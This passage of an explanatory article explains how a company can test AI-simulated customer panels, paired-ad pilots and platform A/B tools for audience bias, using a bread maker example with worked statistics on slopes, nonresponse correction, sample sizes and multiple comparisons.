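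Finally, the company pairs real customers with simulated ones and calculates, for each segment, how much the real answer rises on average when the simulated answer rises by one point. Ideally, this slope is 1. A slope of 0.5 means the simulated differences are twice as large as they should be, and a negative slope means they are in the wrong direction.

| Check | Continue | Be careful | Abandon |
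|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size as a share of the panel | Over 10% | 1–10% | Under 1% |
| Agreement between models on the order of segments (1 is identical) | Over 0.80 | 0.50–0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| Slope within each segment | 0.5–1.5 | Outside that range | Reversed |

The inexpensive checks can give a company reason to abandon a simulated panel, but trusting one always requires answers from real people. In Tigre and Souto's invented example of a new cleaning product, a survey of 200 customers leads the company to trust the panel for young urban women (a slope of 1.12), consider correcting it for suburban men aged 35 to 44 (0.73) and abandon it for rural women over 55 (0.48).

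Tigre and Souto's rule for slopes is less precise than it looks. A slope of 0.48 leads to abandonment in that example, while slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 lead to "correct" in another. Small samples also make slopes unreliable. If real answers vary twice as much as simulated ones and the two are only weakly related, a slope from 50 people has a standard error of about 0.28, so a measured slope of 0.48 could easily be 0.9 in reality. A slope also does not measure the overall level. A panel that rates every bread maker one point too high would have a perfect slope, so the company has to compare the averages as well. Tigre and Souto describe the thresholds as working defaults and advise companies to check whether a slightly different cut-off would change the decision.

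#### When correction fails

Correction uses real answers to estimate the panel's error. Suppose the company invites 500 men and 500 women from its customer list to rate the bread maker, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for both. A fifth of the men reply, with an average rating of 3.2, and half of the women reply, with an average of 3.8. The panel is 0.8 too high for men and 0.2 too high for women. Since half the customers on the list are men, the average error is 0.5 and the corrected rating is 3.5. Averaging all the replies together would give 3.63, because more women replied.

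This works only under three conditions. The company must have a record of everyone it invited, including those who didn't reply. The facts on record must account for any link between replying and liking the product. And every kind of customer must have some chance of replying. A company that buys a ready-made panel of 200 people fails the first condition, because it can't know who declined.

The second condition is the most dangerous because you can't confirm it from the data. If people who like the bread maker are more likely to reply, the men who answered aren't typical of men, but the correction treats them as if they were. Tigre and Souto tested this with survey data in which they knew everyone's answer. They hid some of the answers, with the chance of hiding each one depending on the answer itself. The corrected share of people who would buy was wrong by only 1.8 points, but its 95%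 confidence interval was so narrow that it contained the true share only 4.2% of the time. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded facts, the interval worked as it should.

Tigre and Souto also withdrew an earlier correction. The correction's main term cancelled out algebraically, so it had seemed to work only because the calculation included the real answers. A company that gets a good result from a correction should check whether the real answers alone would have given the same result.

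For the bread maker, it makes sense for the company to keep using the panel to rank designs if the real sample ranks them similarly, but to stop using it to decide whether to advertise to men.

### Test 5: a small paired-ad pilot

No test so far involves the platform, which will make its own predictions about the finished ads. The company can see them at work by buying a small paired-ad test, the method that auditors use. Imana and colleagues stress that their own version relies only on tools available to any regular advertiser. The steps for the bread maker are:

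1. Prepare three versions of the ad with the same text, one showing a woman, one a man and one only the machine.
2. Give them the same audience, goal, budget, schedule and placements, and turn off the platform's AI edits.
3. Assign each eligible person at random to one version, so that nobody sees two.
4. Run all three at the same time until each has reached the planned number of people.
5. Compare the share of women among the people reached.

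If the audience is 64% women for the ad with the woman, 52% for the ad with the man and 58% for the ad with only the machine, the choice of person changes the share of women by 12 percentage points. A company that wants its audience to match its current buyers would choose the ad with only the machine, while one that suspects it has neglected men would choose the ad with the man or run all three.

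#### Why platform A/B tests aren't randomised experiments

Platforms offer a tool for the third step, usually called an A/B test. It randomly decides which ad each person is *eligible* to see, but the platform's algorithm then picks who does see it, and picks different kinds of people for different ads. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used such tools and found that most wrongly presented the results as those of a randomised experiment. The researchers say all the major social media platforms do much the same, according to UBC Sauder, the Canadian business school where two of them work.

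Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that this can even reverse the result. In the invented figures below, the general ad does better with both keen bakers and everybody else, but the platform shows the personalised ad to more of the keen bakers.

| | General ad | Personalised ad |
|---|---|---|
| Keen bakers who respond | 10% | 8% |
| Other people who respond | 4% | 3% |
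| Keen bakers in the audience | 30% | 70% |
| Overall response | 5.8% | 6.5% |

The company sees only the bottom row and concludes that personalisation works. It can't adjust for the mixture, because the platform doesn't report who is a keen baker.

Meta's defence is that advertisers want this figure, because the same algorithm will deliver the full campaign. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Meta employees, make this case in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Across 181,890 A/B tests, they found that 22% of the differences between audiences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points for a trait that half the audience shares, such as being a woman. In Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible for a campaign with a random group who can't see it, only 0.16% of differences were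 that large.

Both sides can be right, depending on what the company wants to know. The A/B tool is suitable for finding out whom the platform will reach, because the different audiences are the result, but they spoil the comparison if the company wants to know which words people prefer. Burtch and colleagues show that an advertiser can reduce the problem by choosing reach as the campaign goal and using the same audience, budget, bidding and placements for every version. They found no sign of imbalance in the few tests set up this strictly, but only three of the 181,890 tests met every condition, and a search of two further years found 17 more. They advise advertisers to check the age and gender figures and be suspicious of any gap between versions that is more than 1.5 times its standard error. With 1,570 people per version, that is a gap of about 2.7 percentage points in women's share.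 Passing this check doesn't prove that the audiences match in other ways.

### How many people the pilot needs

The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing differs, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The corresponding values from the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84. To tell an audience that is 50% women from one that is 55% women, each version therefore needs:

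2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

The number rises steeply as the difference gets smaller.

| Shares of women to tell apart | People per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% and 53% | 4,360 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

The 1,570 observations for each version must be independent, which in practice means they must come from different people. If each person sees the ad four times, 1,570 impressions represent only about 390 people, enough to detect a gap of 10 points but not 5. The company should count people reached rather than impressions. At a hypothetical average price of 20 cents an impression, showing each of three versions once to 1,570 people would cost about $940.

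#### Too many comparisons

A team that compares three pictures, several headlines and a few age groups can easily make 20 comparisons. Even if there are no real differences, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The simplest protection is to name the one or two comparisons that matter before the pilot starts.

If the team needs all 20, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results it accepts. The team lists the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% × 1/20, the next with 5% × 2/20, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. With p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 and the rest larger than 0.05, the first three limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so the team accepts two findings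 and drops the third. Large effects easily remain significant, as all 32 comparisons from one model did when Chen and colleagues applied the method. Le Jeune and colleagues used a similar correction and also ignored associations below a minimum size, which is sensible when a test is so large that trivial differences become significant.

#### Small and overlapping groups

An ad can reach as many women as men and still reach too few older women. If women over 55 should be 10% of the audience and one version cuts them to 8%, they lose a fifth of their share, but detecting that drop takes about 3,200 people per version. Comparing how older women *respond* to two versions is much harder, because a test that needs 1,570 of them per version would have to show each version to 15,700 people if older women made up 10% of the audience.

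The same problem affects the real sample in the fourth test. A survey of 280 people might contain 28 women over 55, too few to judge a panel against. The company can recruit extra older women and weight them down when it calculates overall averages. A larger budget doesn't help with some groups. Meta doesn't report race to advertisers, so an ordinary pilot can't show whether an ad reaches Black women. The company can still check how its copy and pictures represent them.

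### How well the tests predict a live campaign

The first two tests describe the ads themselves, so their results hold as long as the company publishes those ads unchanged. The other three predict behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven. No published study appears to have taken one product through all five tests and compared the results with those of a full campaign.

The evidence for using models to score ads before launch is weak. El Fraihi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate ads for 20 articles. It rated ads with a personalised tone the least persuasive of the three personalised kinds, at 2.79 out of 5 against 2.90 and 2.98. In a live test of ads for one article, the ad with a personalised tone did best among women and young adults but worst of the written ads among men and older people. An average rating couldn't have revealed that split, although one article is a small test of the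 ratings. Surveys of real people did little better, as their choices between the ads didn't reliably match the results on the platform.

How well simulated customers match real ones depends on the task. In data that Tigre and Souto analysed, 43.1% of answers from digital twins of about 2,000 people were to buy a grocery product at the price shown, against 44.1% of the real people's answers. The twins were much worse at reproducing common errors of reasoning. Both purchase figures come from survey answers, though, and a company that sells bread makers needs to know what people actually buy.

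A paid pilot should be the best guide to who will see the ads, since it uses the same system that will deliver the campaign. But its budget, season and competing advertisers will differ from the campaign's. Because the size of the budget alone can change the audience, the pilot should spend at the campaign's daily rate, even if it then lasts only a few hours. Running it on two or three separate days would show how much the audience varies when the ad stays the same.

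### What to monitor after the launch

Because the platform may alter an ad's text or pictures, the company should save a copy of every ad as it appears and repeat the counts from the second test on those copies. It should also record the number of people reached and the number of impressions by sex and age each week, since either can change without the other.

A weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. If the company acts only when the test fails two weeks running, it can expect about one every eight years. In a large campaign even tiny shifts are statistically significant, so the company also needs to set a minimum shift to act on, such as 5 points away from the audience in the pilot.

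Audience figures don't show whether the ads work equally well for men and women. To find out, the company can run a separate Lift test for each sex and compare the extra sales. Purchases are rare, so these tests suit a campaign that lasts months better than one that lasts a week.

Under Tigre and Souto's rule, the team should check a panel again whenever the model or prompt changes, and the same reasoning applies to copy and pictures. A supplier may update its model without much notice, so the company should store the 1,000 ads from the first test and generate a smaller batch with the same prompts every month. If the share of Simon's ads that mention a family changes by more than it did when the prompt was reworded, somebody should read the new ads before they run.
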